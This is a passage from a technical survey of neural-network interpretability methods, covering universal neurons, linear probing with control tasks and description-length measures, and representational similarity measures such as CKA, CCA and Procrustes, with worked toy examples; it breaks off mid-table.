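Cintas and colleagues also counted the units the scan selected for several personas. All five ethical theories shared 719 of the layer's 4,096 units, and each had only 15 to 57 unique units. The four political personas shared 386 units and had 84 to 227 unique units each. The researchers conclude that ethical views overlap more in the network than political ones. The shared units could also respond to something the matching statements have in common, such as their tone. The p-values cannot show which explanation is right, because they only measure how unusual an activation is relative to a background. Any meaning comes from the labels the researchers gave their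 sentences.

Two papers from 2026 change the statistic or the unit of description. *On Emergent Social World Models* runs a t-test on each unit to compare its average activation on target inputs, such as questions about what somebody believes, with its average on control inputs. This gives one number per unit rather than one per activation, and it still depends on the choice of controls. *Many Are My Names* also studies personas but replaces units with sparse autoencoder features, on the grounds that these are generally easier to interpret.

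### What units respond to, and whether they recur

Network Dissection, introduced in 2017, is a method for naming what a unit responds to. It compares the parts of images where the unit is most active with regions that people have labelled, and names the unit after the best match, so it can only find concepts that somebody has labelled in advance. Researchers later adapted the method to audio models, according to *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025).

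Units may not be the best things to name. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) scored directions in a convolutional network by how similar their five most activating images were. In the early layer they studied, directions found by clustering the activations scored higher than the layer's 256 units. The comparison somewhat favours clustering, because clustering groups images that the network already treats as similar. The score agreed only moderately with human judgements, and only in early layers.

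A name is more useful if units with the same role appear in other networks. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, 2024) looked for such units in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens and, for each unit, found the unit in each of the other four networks whose activations correlated with it most strongly. With so many candidates, some will correlate by chance, so they repeated the search after randomly rotating each layer of the other networks and subtracted the best correlation found there. If a unit's best matches have an average correlation of 0.8 before rotation and 0.2 after, its excess correlation is 0.6.

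Gurnee and colleagues call a unit universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though they acknowledge that no threshold is principled. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 units (about 1.3 per cent) met this threshold. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and 4.2 per cent in the small GPT-2. Most of these units had a clear interpretation. For example, one was active when the previous token contained a comma, and another was active in medical texts. They also tended to be inactive on most inputs and strongly active on a few, as we would expect of units that respond to one specific thing.

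Gurnee and colleagues chose these networks because they had the same architecture and training data, the most favourable conditions for finding matches. Descriptions of single units therefore transfer poorly even between networks that should be as alike as possible, although the few that do transfer are among the easiest to understand.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed the small GPT-2 networks through training. The share of universal units rose from 4.7 per cent after 100,000 steps to 5.7 per cent after 300,000, and more than 80 per cent of the units that were universal at one checkpoint remained so at the next. They required a match in only one other network at a time, so their shares are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The share depended more on the threshold than on the amount of training. At 300,000 steps, 11.3 per cent of units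 passed a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4 per cent passed 0.6.

They also report that setting all universal units to zero changed the network's predictions substantially, while setting all the others to zero changed them very little. This would mean about 94 per cent of the units hardly matter, a result surprising enough to need replication. Much of the effect came from universal units in the first layer, so a fairer control would set equal numbers of universal and other units to zero in the same layers.

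### The effect of rotation

Gurnee and colleagues use a rotated baseline to test whether the axes of single units are special. P-values also depend on these axes. With the four pictures as the small network's background set, lighting the right pixel gives unit 1 a p-value of 0.4 in network A and 0.6 in its rotated copy B, although both networks give the same answers.

This is less of a concern for the units that Gurnee and colleagues studied, because those units are in layers with a privileged basis. Cintas and colleagues scanned activations in Llama3's residual stream, which has none. A rotated copy of Llama3 could produce the same text but have a different number of units shared by the five ethical theories. Training may favour the original axes enough to make the count of 719 meaningful, and repeating the scan on randomly rotated activations would test this directly.

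## Probing: predicting a chosen property from activations

A p-value shows that an activation is unusual, but a researcher still has to work out what the activation means. In probing, the researcher first chooses a property, such as whether a word is a noun, and then trains a probe to predict it from the activations.

### How a linear probe works

Alain and Bengio (2016) applied the simplest kind of probe to image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Their procedure has five steps.

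1. Run the trained network on a set of inputs and record the activations of one layer. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.
2. Label each input with the chosen property.
3. Fit a linear classifier to part of the data.
4. Test the classifier on the inputs held out from the fitting.
5. Repeat with a new classifier for every other layer.

The classifier turns an activation vector h into one probability per label by computing softmax(Wh + b). W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of offsets, and softmax converts any list of numbers into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p over the inputs, where p is the probability given to the correct label. The cross-entropy has no local minima worse than the global minimum, so the random seed should matter much less for a linear probe than for a sparse autoencoder.

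Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a convolutional network that classifies photographs, for the classes it had learned to recognize. The probe's error on held-out photographs was 99 per cent at the input, 76 per cent after seven of the 16 blocks, and 31 per cent after the last. The error fell at almost every block, although training directly rewards making the classes linearly readable only at the final layer.

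Testing the probe on held-out inputs is essential because some layers are very wide. If a layer has more units than there are training inputs, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Alain and Bengio also probed Inception v3, where some layers have a few million units, so they fitted the probe to a random subset of the units.

A probe can score well on held-out data even if the network hasn't learned the property. Alain and Bengio also probed a small digit-recognition network before training it. The probe's error fell from 8 per cent at the input to 2 per cent in later layers, whose weights were still random. The probe had learned to recognize digits, and the random layers happened to make that easier. A probe's accuracy therefore depends on both the activations and the probe, and most later work on probing is an attempt to separate their effects.

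### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed giving the probe a second task that it can learn only by memorizing. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model from before transformers became dominant, for each word's part of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always be tagged as a verb, for example. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so the probe has to recognize each word and remember its tag.

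Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For a linear probe on ELMo's first layer, it was 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 percentage points. Hewitt and Liang also tried probes with a hidden layer, which can learn nonlinear rules.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
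| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task, so its advantage on the real task may come from memorizing. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to limit probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6 per cent) than on its first, and barely more accurate than on layers with random weights (96.3 per cent). But its selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the random layers. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe has to rely more on information the network draws from context.

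On the harder task of finding which word each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer was 92.3 per cent accurate and a simpler one 89.0 per cent. The more accurate probe had a selectivity of −0.7, which means it did better on random labels than on real ones. Hewitt and Liang accept that researchers may still prefer such a probe when some of the information is encoded nonlinearly.

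Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that selectivity penalizes memorizing, although learning words is a large part of learning a language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48 per cent on the control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Control accuracy measures a probe's capacity to memorize only if the activations contain nothing that helps with the control task. But activations do identify words, more clearly in some layers than in others, and Hewitt and Liang rely on this to explain the difference between ELMo's layers. Selectivity is therefore best for comparing probes on the same layer, and harder to interpret across layers.

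Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning to predict whether patching them into another run will recover the correct answer. Patching succeeds more often with activations from earlier positions in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by recognizing position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes scored higher on the real labels, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

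### Description length

A probe's accuracy doesn't measure the effort needed to achieve it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this effort by treating probing as data compression. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so a probe that predicts the labels well shortens the message. But Bob also needs the probe, and a complicated probe takes more bits to send.

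The online code avoids sending the probe at all. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without any probe, which costs log₂ K bits per label when there are K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, and retrain on everything sent so far. The total length is

t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(next block of labels | its activations),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

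Suppose there are eight yes/no labels to encode. The first two take 1 bit each. If a probe trained on those two gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 for each of the next two labels, they take 0.32 bits each. If the retrained probe gives 0.95 for each of the last four, they take 0.07 bits each. The total is about 2.9 bits, compared with 8 bits without a probe. A probe that needs more examples to learn the property produces a longer code, even if its final accuracy is the same.

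The variational code does send the probe, as a distribution β over its weights θ. Its length is

KL(β‖α) − E[Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ)],

where α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand, and E averages over weights drawn from β. The KL divergence is the cost of the probe, and the rest is the cost of the labels.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo using a probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 holds the word vectors, which don't yet depend on context. The table gives variational code lengths in thousands of bits.

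| Layer | Accuracy, real task | Accuracy, control task | Code length, real task | Code length, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs, and the random tags needed the longer code in all of them, while accuracy gave the wrong ordering in eight. Accuracy also ranked layers 1 and 2 differently depending on the probe's random seed, but the two layers' code lengths differed clearly whatever the seed.

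Description length also separates trained networks from random ones better than accuracy does. On another dataset, a part-of-speech probe reached 97.8 per cent accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 95.7 per cent on a version with random weights above layer 0, while the codes were 209,000 and 273,000 bits long. The one exception across seven tasks was coreference, which means deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. Its variational code was slightly longer for the trained second layer than for the random one, although its online code was shorter for the trained layer. The two codes usually agree, but a small difference in one of them is weak evidence.

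### The mutual-information argument

Pimentel and colleagues reject the preference for simple probes altogether. In their view, probing estimates mutual information, the amount by which knowing the representation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T|R).

H(T) is the entropy of the labels, their uncertainty in bits, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A probe's cross-entropy can't be lower than H(T|R), except by chance on a finite sample, so subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest bound, so researchers should use the strongest probe they can train.

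The same reasoning has an awkward consequence. Processing data can't add information about a label, so BERT's representation of a sentence S can't contain more information about T than S does. If BERT also gives every sentence a different representation, somebody could in principle recover the sentence from it, and recovering it can't add information either. Therefore

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S),

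and the two quantities must be equal. An untrained network that keeps sentences distinct would contain just as much information. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about the representation.

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, in eleven languages. For English, the part-of-speech labels had an entropy of 3.61 bits. A strong probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4 per cent of the labels' entropy. The estimated gain was negative in six languages. The true gain in mutual information cannot be negative, because BERT's representation determines the word and therefore its fastText vector. They attribute the negative values to limited training data and suggest that future work should measure how easily a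 probe can extract information.

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) revises the argument that processing cannot add information so that it accounts for limited data. Its measure, Bayesian mutual information, is how much a probe can extract after training on a given amount of data, and processing can increase this amount. With very few examples, probes trained on BERT's long vectors overfit and did worse than a guess based on label frequencies. The original argument is valid, but it assumes unlimited data and computation, which would make a trained network unnecessary.

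### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, limit the predictor instead of the data. They choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and define the remaining uncertainty about Y given X as the lowest cross-entropy that any member of V can reach:

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)].

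The usable information is then

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X),

where ∅ means that the predictor receives no input. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information, so the argument of Pimentel and colleagues covers one extreme choice of V.

The small network shows how much the choice matters. Suppose we probe network A for whether the lit pixel is on the horizontal axis (right or left) or the vertical axis (top or bottom). The horizontal pictures have activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the vertical ones have (0, 1) and (0, −1). No straight line separates the two groups. The linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives both answers a probability of 0.5 for every picture, so the usable information is 0 bits, although the mutual information is 1 bit. If we replace the activations with their absolute values, both horizontal pictures become (1, 0) and both vertical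 ones become (0, 1). A linear probe can then separate them with near certainty, and the usable information rises to 1 bit.

Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the decrypted text but far less usable information for any reader without the key. Usable information can therefore increase from the input to a later layer, and most people who train probes want to find out whether it does.

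In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) used the theory to answer the question about ELMo's layers that arose from selectivity. They trained one probe on a layer's activations joined to the word's context-free vector, and another on the context-free vector alone. The difference in performance measures what the layer adds. Subtracting the context-free vectors' score from each layer's score gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the gap between the layers therefore came from information already in the word vectors.

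Any measurement of usable information depends on the family V. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately don't recommend a particular one, and instead treat the choice as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property. Linear probes remain common for practical reasons. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, points out that they need only a few hundred labelled examples and one matrix multiplication per input. These are good reasons to try a linear probe first, but if it fails, the property may still be there in another form, as in the horizontal-or-vertical example.

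### When the data change

Held-out inputs usually come from the same dataset as the training inputs, so testing on them can't show that a probe relies on something peculiar to that dataset. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an example of this problem. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to predict whether a statement was true, and Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that such probes fail when statements are changed in simple ways, such as by negation. The probes may have learned something that was only correlated with truth in the training data.

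A probe can perform poorly on new data even when the activations still contain the information it predicts. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examines probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. These probes performed much worse on other datasets, especially on tasks with long answers, but new linear probes trained on each of those datasets worked well. The relation between activations and correctness differed between datasets. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that long inputs and conversations with several turns are also difficult for probes.

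Probes can remain useful when the text they are applied to changes. *Legible Failures* (2026) tests probes that detect when a language model has mixed up which item in a text goes with which. After training, the researchers froze the probes and tested them on new vocabulary, new filler text and a different amount of interfering material. In all six models, the probe still detected errors better than the model's confidence did after each change, by 0.10 on average. Each change affected only one aspect of an artificial task, which is probably easier to handle than a new dataset.

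Sometimes a probe only detects words that a simple text classifier would also detect. Tsatsos tested for this in probes for harmful requests, using XSTest, a set of prompts in which the same alarming words appear in safe and unsafe requests, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. He measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a random safe one. On XSTest, the probes beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20. On other prompts the margin was as small as 0.03 for some models, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

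The label can also be misleading. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), one probe separates questions that a model answers correctly from those it does not. The three models tested declined to answer most questions, and these refusals made up 68 to 92 per cent of their failures. The probe therefore mostly predicts whether the model will decline, which is hard to tell from the probe's name or accuracy.

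### When the layer or model changes

Researchers normally train a separate probe for each layer, and the best layer for a property can be hard to identify. Tsatsos chose the layer for probing harmfulness separately for eight overlapping sets of training prompts. The choice ranged from layer 12 to layer 23 in Llama-3.1-8B and from layer 27 to layer 45 in Qwen2.5-14B. This variation may only mean that many layers work about equally well, but claims about where a model represents harmfulness are unreliable as a result.

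Moving a probe between models is easiest when one model is derived from the other. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a model further trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

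A rotation of θ degrees alone would leave cos θ of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts along the old direction, which is 0.82 to 0.86 for the reasoning models. The probes kept 0.88 to 0.98. Tsatsos suggests that the direction had partly turned towards directions along which the prompts barely vary, which has little effect on the scores. The rotation was also no larger than for 38 directions unrelated to safety. These results cover only one property and two model developers, but they show that an easily measured change in a representation can make little difference to a probe.

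Probes do not transfer directly between unrelated models, even when their layers have the same width. The output weights of network A, 1 and 1, form a perfect probe for whether the lit pixel is at the right or the top. On B, the rotated copy of A, the same weights give 1.42 for right, −1.42 for left and 0 for both top and bottom, so the probe can no longer distinguish top from bottom. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same failure for probes moved directly between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates. On trivia questions, the moved probes had an average AUC of 0.48, slightly below chance, compared with 0.966 for probes used on the model they were trained on.

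The same paper restores most of the performance by replacing each input's activations with their similarities to the activations of 300 fixed inputs, called anchors, in the same model. Suppose the pictures with the right and top pixels lit are the anchors for the small network. If we measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between activation vectors, the bottom picture has similarities of 0 and −1 to the two anchors in both A and B, because rotation preserves angles. A probe trained on these similarities in A therefore works in B. For Llama and Mistral, this method reached an average AUC of 0.94.

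Another approach learns a linear map between the models. Suppose a matrix M approximately maps model B's activations x_B to model A's activations on the same inputs. A probe w for A, applied to the mapped activations, gives the score w·(Mx_B) = (Mᵀw)·x_B, so Mᵀw is a probe for B. How well this probe works depends on how well M fits. The theorem of Roeder and colleagues guarantees a linear map only for the final representation of models with identical outputs, so for other layers one has to measure the fit.

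*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that probes transferred from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M worked reasonably well on most datasets. They failed on data about programming languages and human languages, but retraining them on the same transferred features solved the problem, so the failure came from the probes' weights rather than the features. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* finds that the direction that best predicts a property differs from the one that most effectively changes the model's behaviour, so a successful transfer of one is little evidence that the other will transfer.

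### How general a battery of probes can be

Alain and Bengio describe probing as asking whether a part of the network contains information about some factor, which the researcher chooses. To describe a layer more fully, researchers train many probes, each for a different factor. For example, Voita and Titov use seven tasks, ranging from identifying parts of speech to identifying relations between things named in a sentence.

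A battery of probes has several advantages as a general description. The same inputs and labels work for any layer of any architecture, and the scores are comparable even when the layers have different widths. If the probes are linear and their weights aren't penalized, applying an invertible linear map to the activations doesn't change the best score, so networks A, B and C would get identical results. Each score also has a name that people can understand.

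Probing is limited to the properties that someone chooses to test. A linear probe for a yes/no property reads one direction, so 50 such probes examine at most 50 directions in a layer that may have 4,096 dimensions. Their scores don't show how much of what the layer encodes lies outside those directions. Choosing properties that matter for many tasks makes a set of probes more useful, but the resulting description still depends on which properties were chosen and on the peculiarities of the datasets that supplied the labels.

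A battery of probes also can't show whether the network uses the information the probes detect, so some researchers remove that information and observe what changes. Others use probes to test the features of sparse autoencoders. Researchers can avoid choosing properties by comparing whole representations. Some similarity scores amount to an average over many possible linear probes, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) connects probing and representation comparison through usable information.

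## Similarity measures: comparing two sets of activations

A similarity measure compares all the activations of one layer with all those of another and gives a single score for how alike the two representations are. It requires only two networks and a set of inputs, with no labels, unlike a probe. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues covers more than 30 such measures, but most uses involve only a few families of them.

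### Layers of different widths

Suppose network D solves the four-pixel task with four units, one per pixel, and each unit outputs 1 when its pixel is lit and 0 otherwise. Network A has only two units, so we can't subtract one representation from the other.

We could instead predict one representation from the other with linear regression and score the result by R², the share of the variation the prediction explains. D predicts A perfectly, because unit 1 of A equals D's "right" unit minus its "left" unit. But A explains only two thirds of the variation in D. The remaining third is the difference between horizontal and vertical pixels, which no linear probe can read from A. Williams and colleagues point out that this score depends on which network we treat as the predictor. Of the measures below, only PWCCA has the same problem.

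These measures handle layers of unequal width in different ways. Representational similarity analysis, centred kernel alignment and nearest-neighbour measures compare the inputs with each other inside each network, which gives a table with one row and one column per input, whatever the width. Canonical correlation analysis looks for matching directions in the two layers. Procrustes measures add columns of zeros to the narrower representation, then rotate one representation onto the other.

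In the formulas, R and R′ are the two representations after subtracting each unit's average over the inputs. Each has N rows. For A, B and C these averages are already zero. ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M.

### Representational similarity analysis

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in neuroscience in 2008. It first computes the similarity or distance between every pair of inputs within each network, S_ij = s(R_i, R_j), and then compares the two lists of N(N−1)/2 values:

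RSA(R, R′) = s_out(v(S), v(S′)),

where v(S) lists the entries of S below the diagonal. The usual choice for s_out is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values.

RSA is a framework rather than one measure, and the choice of s can change the result completely. With Euclidean distances, A and B score 1 because rotation preserves every distance, but A and C score 0. Both pairs of opposite pixels are the farthest apart in A, whereas in C right and left are the farthest apart and top and bottom are the closest, and these two effects cancel. If we instead use the cosine of the angle between activation vectors, A and C score 1, because stretching the first axis happens to leave the angles between these four vectors unchanged.

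### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the units in each layer such that the two sums are as strongly correlated as possible:

ρ₁ = max over w, w′ of ⟨Rw, R′w′⟩ / (‖Rw‖ ‖R′w′‖).

CCA then finds the most correlated pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and repeats this until it has m correlations, where m is the width of the narrower layer. The score is usually their average, (1/m) Σᵢ ρᵢ, or the average of their squares. Invertible linear maps don't change the score, so A scores 1 with both B and C.

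Two variants try to reduce the influence of noisy directions. Singular value CCA (SVCCA), which Raghu and colleagues proposed in 2017, first applies principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations vary most. It keeps enough of these to explain a fixed share of the variance, usually 99 per cent, and then runs ordinary CCA. The first step makes SVCCA sensitive to stretching in principle, but A and C still score 1. The first axis of C accounts for just over 99 per cent of its variance, so SVCCA discards the second axis and, with it, the difference between top and bottom. The score does not reflect this loss because the remaining direction correlates perfectly with a direction in A.

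Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA; Morcos et al., 2018) keeps all the directions but replaces the plain average with the weighted average Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ. The weight αᵢ is proportional to Σⱼ |⟨Rwᵢ, Rⱼ⟩|, where Rⱼ is the column for unit j, so directions that resemble the original units count more. The measure is asymmetric because the weights come from only one of the two networks. Every canonical correlation between A and C is 1, so no choice of weights can lower their score.

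### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing networks. Its linear version is

CKA(R, R′) = ‖RᵀR′‖² / (‖RᵀR‖ ‖R′ᵀR′‖).

This is also the cosine of the angle between RRᵀ and R′R′ᵀ, the tables of dot products between inputs, if we treat each table as one long vector. Linear CKA does not change under rotation, reflection or uniform scaling, so A and B score 1.

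For A and C, the matrix AᵀC has 20 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is 400 + 4 = 404. AᵀA has 2 and 2 on its diagonal, so its norm is 2.83. CᵀC has 200 and 2, so its norm is 200.01. The score is 404 / (2.83 × 200.01), or about 0.71. The same formula works for layers of different widths and gives 0.82 for A and the four-unit network D.

CKA can also use other kernels, which are formulas for the similarity between two inputs. The most common alternative is the RBF kernel, which gives weight mainly to inputs that lie close together.

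### Procrustes and shape metrics

The orthogonal Procrustes distance measures how closely one representation can fit the other after the best possible rotation or reflection Q:

d²(R, R′) = min over Q of ‖RQ − R′‖² = ‖R‖² + ‖R′‖² − 2‖RᵀR′‖_*.

The last term uses the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. For AᵀC this is 20 + 2 = 22. Researchers often divide each representation by its Frobenius norm first, so that uniform scaling doesn't matter and d² lies between 0 and 2. With this normalization, d² is 0 for A and B and 0.45 for A and C.

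Williams and colleagues place this distance in a larger family of shape metrics. One is the angle between the normalized representations after the best alignment, which is 0 degrees for A and B and 39 degrees for A and C. The alignment can be restricted to a smaller set than all rotations, such as permutations of units. To make the metric unaffected by more than rotations, they first partly whiten the activations, which reduces the differences in variance between directions. A parameter α sets the amount of whitening. At α = 1 there is none, and at α = 0 the metric is unaffected by any invertible linear map, like CCA. The angle between A and C is 39 degrees at α = 1, 36 at α = 0.5 and 0 at α = 0.

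Shape metrics also satisfy the triangle inequality, which the usual versions of CCA, RSA and CKA do not. For example, a network that has only A's unit 1 and another that has only A's unit 2 each have a linear CKA of 0.71 with A, but their CKA with each other is 0. If we use 1 − CKA as a distance, both are 0.29 from A but 1 from each other, which is more than the 0.58 that the triangle inequality allows. Clustering algorithms can give wrong results with such distances. Using the angle whose cosine is the CKA solves the problem in this example, because the angles are 45, 45 and 90 degrees. Williams and colleagues similarly turn the average canonical correlation into a metric by taking its arccosine after whitening.

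### Nearest neighbours

Neighbourhood measures ignore most distances and ask only which inputs lie closest together. For each input i, let N(i) be its k nearest neighbours in one network and N′(i) its k nearest in the other. The Jaccard similarity is the number of inputs in both sets divided by the number in either set, averaged over all inputs. Mutual nearest neighbours is almost the same measure, but divides by k:

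(1/N) Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k.

If two networks share five of ten nearest neighbours for every input, they score 0.5 on mutual nearest neighbours and 0.33 on Jaccard similarity. Rotating or uniformly scaling the activations changes neither score, whether neighbours are found by cosine similarity or Euclidean distance.

With k = 2 and Euclidean distances, each picture's two nearest neighbours in A are the pictures with adjacent pixels. In C, the picture closest to "top" is "bottom", which leaves room for only one of the two adjacent pictures. The top and bottom pictures therefore keep half of their neighbours and the other two keep all of theirs, which gives a score of 0.75.

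### Why the scores disagree

| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with Euclidean distances | 1 | 0 |
| RSA with cosine similarity | 1 | 1 |
| CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.71 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (0 = identical) | 0 | 0.45 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, Euclidean, k = 2 | 1 | 0.75 |

All of these calculations are correct. A canonical correlation of 1 means that a linear map can turn A into C without losing any information. A CKA of 0.71 means that the two networks distribute their variance differently, not that 29 per cent of the information is missing. Stretching C's first axis by a thousand instead of ten would lower CKA only from 0.714 to 0.707. A network that has lost its second unit entirely also has a CKA of 0.707 with A.

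The opposite error is more serious. If we set C's second unit to zero for every picture, the network can no longer distinguish top from bottom and gets one of its four answers wrong. The linear CKA between C and this damaged copy is still 0.99995, because CKA weights directions according to their variance, and the second axis of C has only a hundredth of the variance of the first.

### Scores as agreement between decoders

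*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) connects these scores to probing by showing that several popular measures equal the average similarity, or the average distance, between the outputs of linear decoders trained on the two representations. The measures differ in how they penalize the decoders' weights. Ridge regression, a standard way to fit a linear probe, illustrates the argument.

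Let z be a list of N numbers, one per input, that a decoder should predict. Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimize ‖z − Rw‖² + λ‖w‖², where a larger λ penalizes large weights more. Its predictions are Kz, with

K = R(RᵀR + λI)⁻¹Rᵀ.

A decoder for the other network predicts K′z in the same way. The dot product of the two sets of predictions, zᵀKK′z, measures how well they agree on this target. Averaged over random targets whose entries are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so that E[zzᵀ] = I, the agreement is tr(KK′), the sum of the diagonal entries of KK′. Dividing this average by √(tr(K²) tr(K′²)) gives identical representations a score of 1.

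If λ is 0, this ratio is the mean squared canonical correlation for two layers of equal width whose units are linearly independent. If λ is very large, K is almost exactly RRᵀ/λ, the λs cancel, and the ratio is linear CKA. For A and C, the ratio falls from 1 at λ = 0 to 0.95 at λ = 2, and approaches 0.71 as λ grows. Without a penalty, decoders for both networks can predict left against right and top against bottom equally well. With a heavy penalty, predictions from C's decoder are 100 times as large for left against right as for top against bottom, while predictions from A's decoder are equally large for both.

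This makes the disagreement between CCA and CKA easier to interpret, but the average covers every possible target, including arbitrary labels that nobody would want to predict. Two representations can have high average agreement and still differ on the one property a researcher cares about. Harvey and colleagues suggest that future work change the assumption about targets. GULP, another measure in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, instead reports the largest expected difference between the predictions of two ridge-regression decoders, over all targets up to a fixed size.

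*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* starts from a definition that involves no particular decoder. Two representations Z₁ and Z₂ of an input X are similar if

I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0,

so that anyone who knows one of them can learn nothing more about the input from the other. A, B, C and D all satisfy this perfectly, so, as with mutual information in probing, the definition is informative only with a limit on the decoder.

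### Testing the measures against behaviour

Similarity measures don't all give similar results on real networks, so the choice of measure matters. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposes that a good measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do and insensitive to changes that don't.

They first compared pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random seed. According to PWCCA, the seventh layers of two such models were farther apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. By this measure, changing the seed seemed to matter more than changing the layer. CKA could distinguish the other model's seventh layer from layers 4 and 10 of the same model, and Procrustes could distinguish layers that were four or five apart.

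Ding and colleagues then deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with those along which the activations varied least. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the distance, on the same measure, between two models trained from different seeds. Before any deletion, a probe for whether a film review was positive had 80 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50 per cent.

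| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did best on seeds and worst on deletion, the same weakness as in the damaged copy of C. To explain it, Ding and colleagues use two representations that differ only in how far they stretch the same axes. Procrustes adds up the squared differences between the amounts of stretching, and CCA ignores these differences. CKA depends on the squares of the amounts, so the largest amounts dominate.

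A more systematic test correlated the distance between representations with the difference in accuracy. The table shows the Spearman correlations for the language models.

| What differed between the models | Accuracy compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
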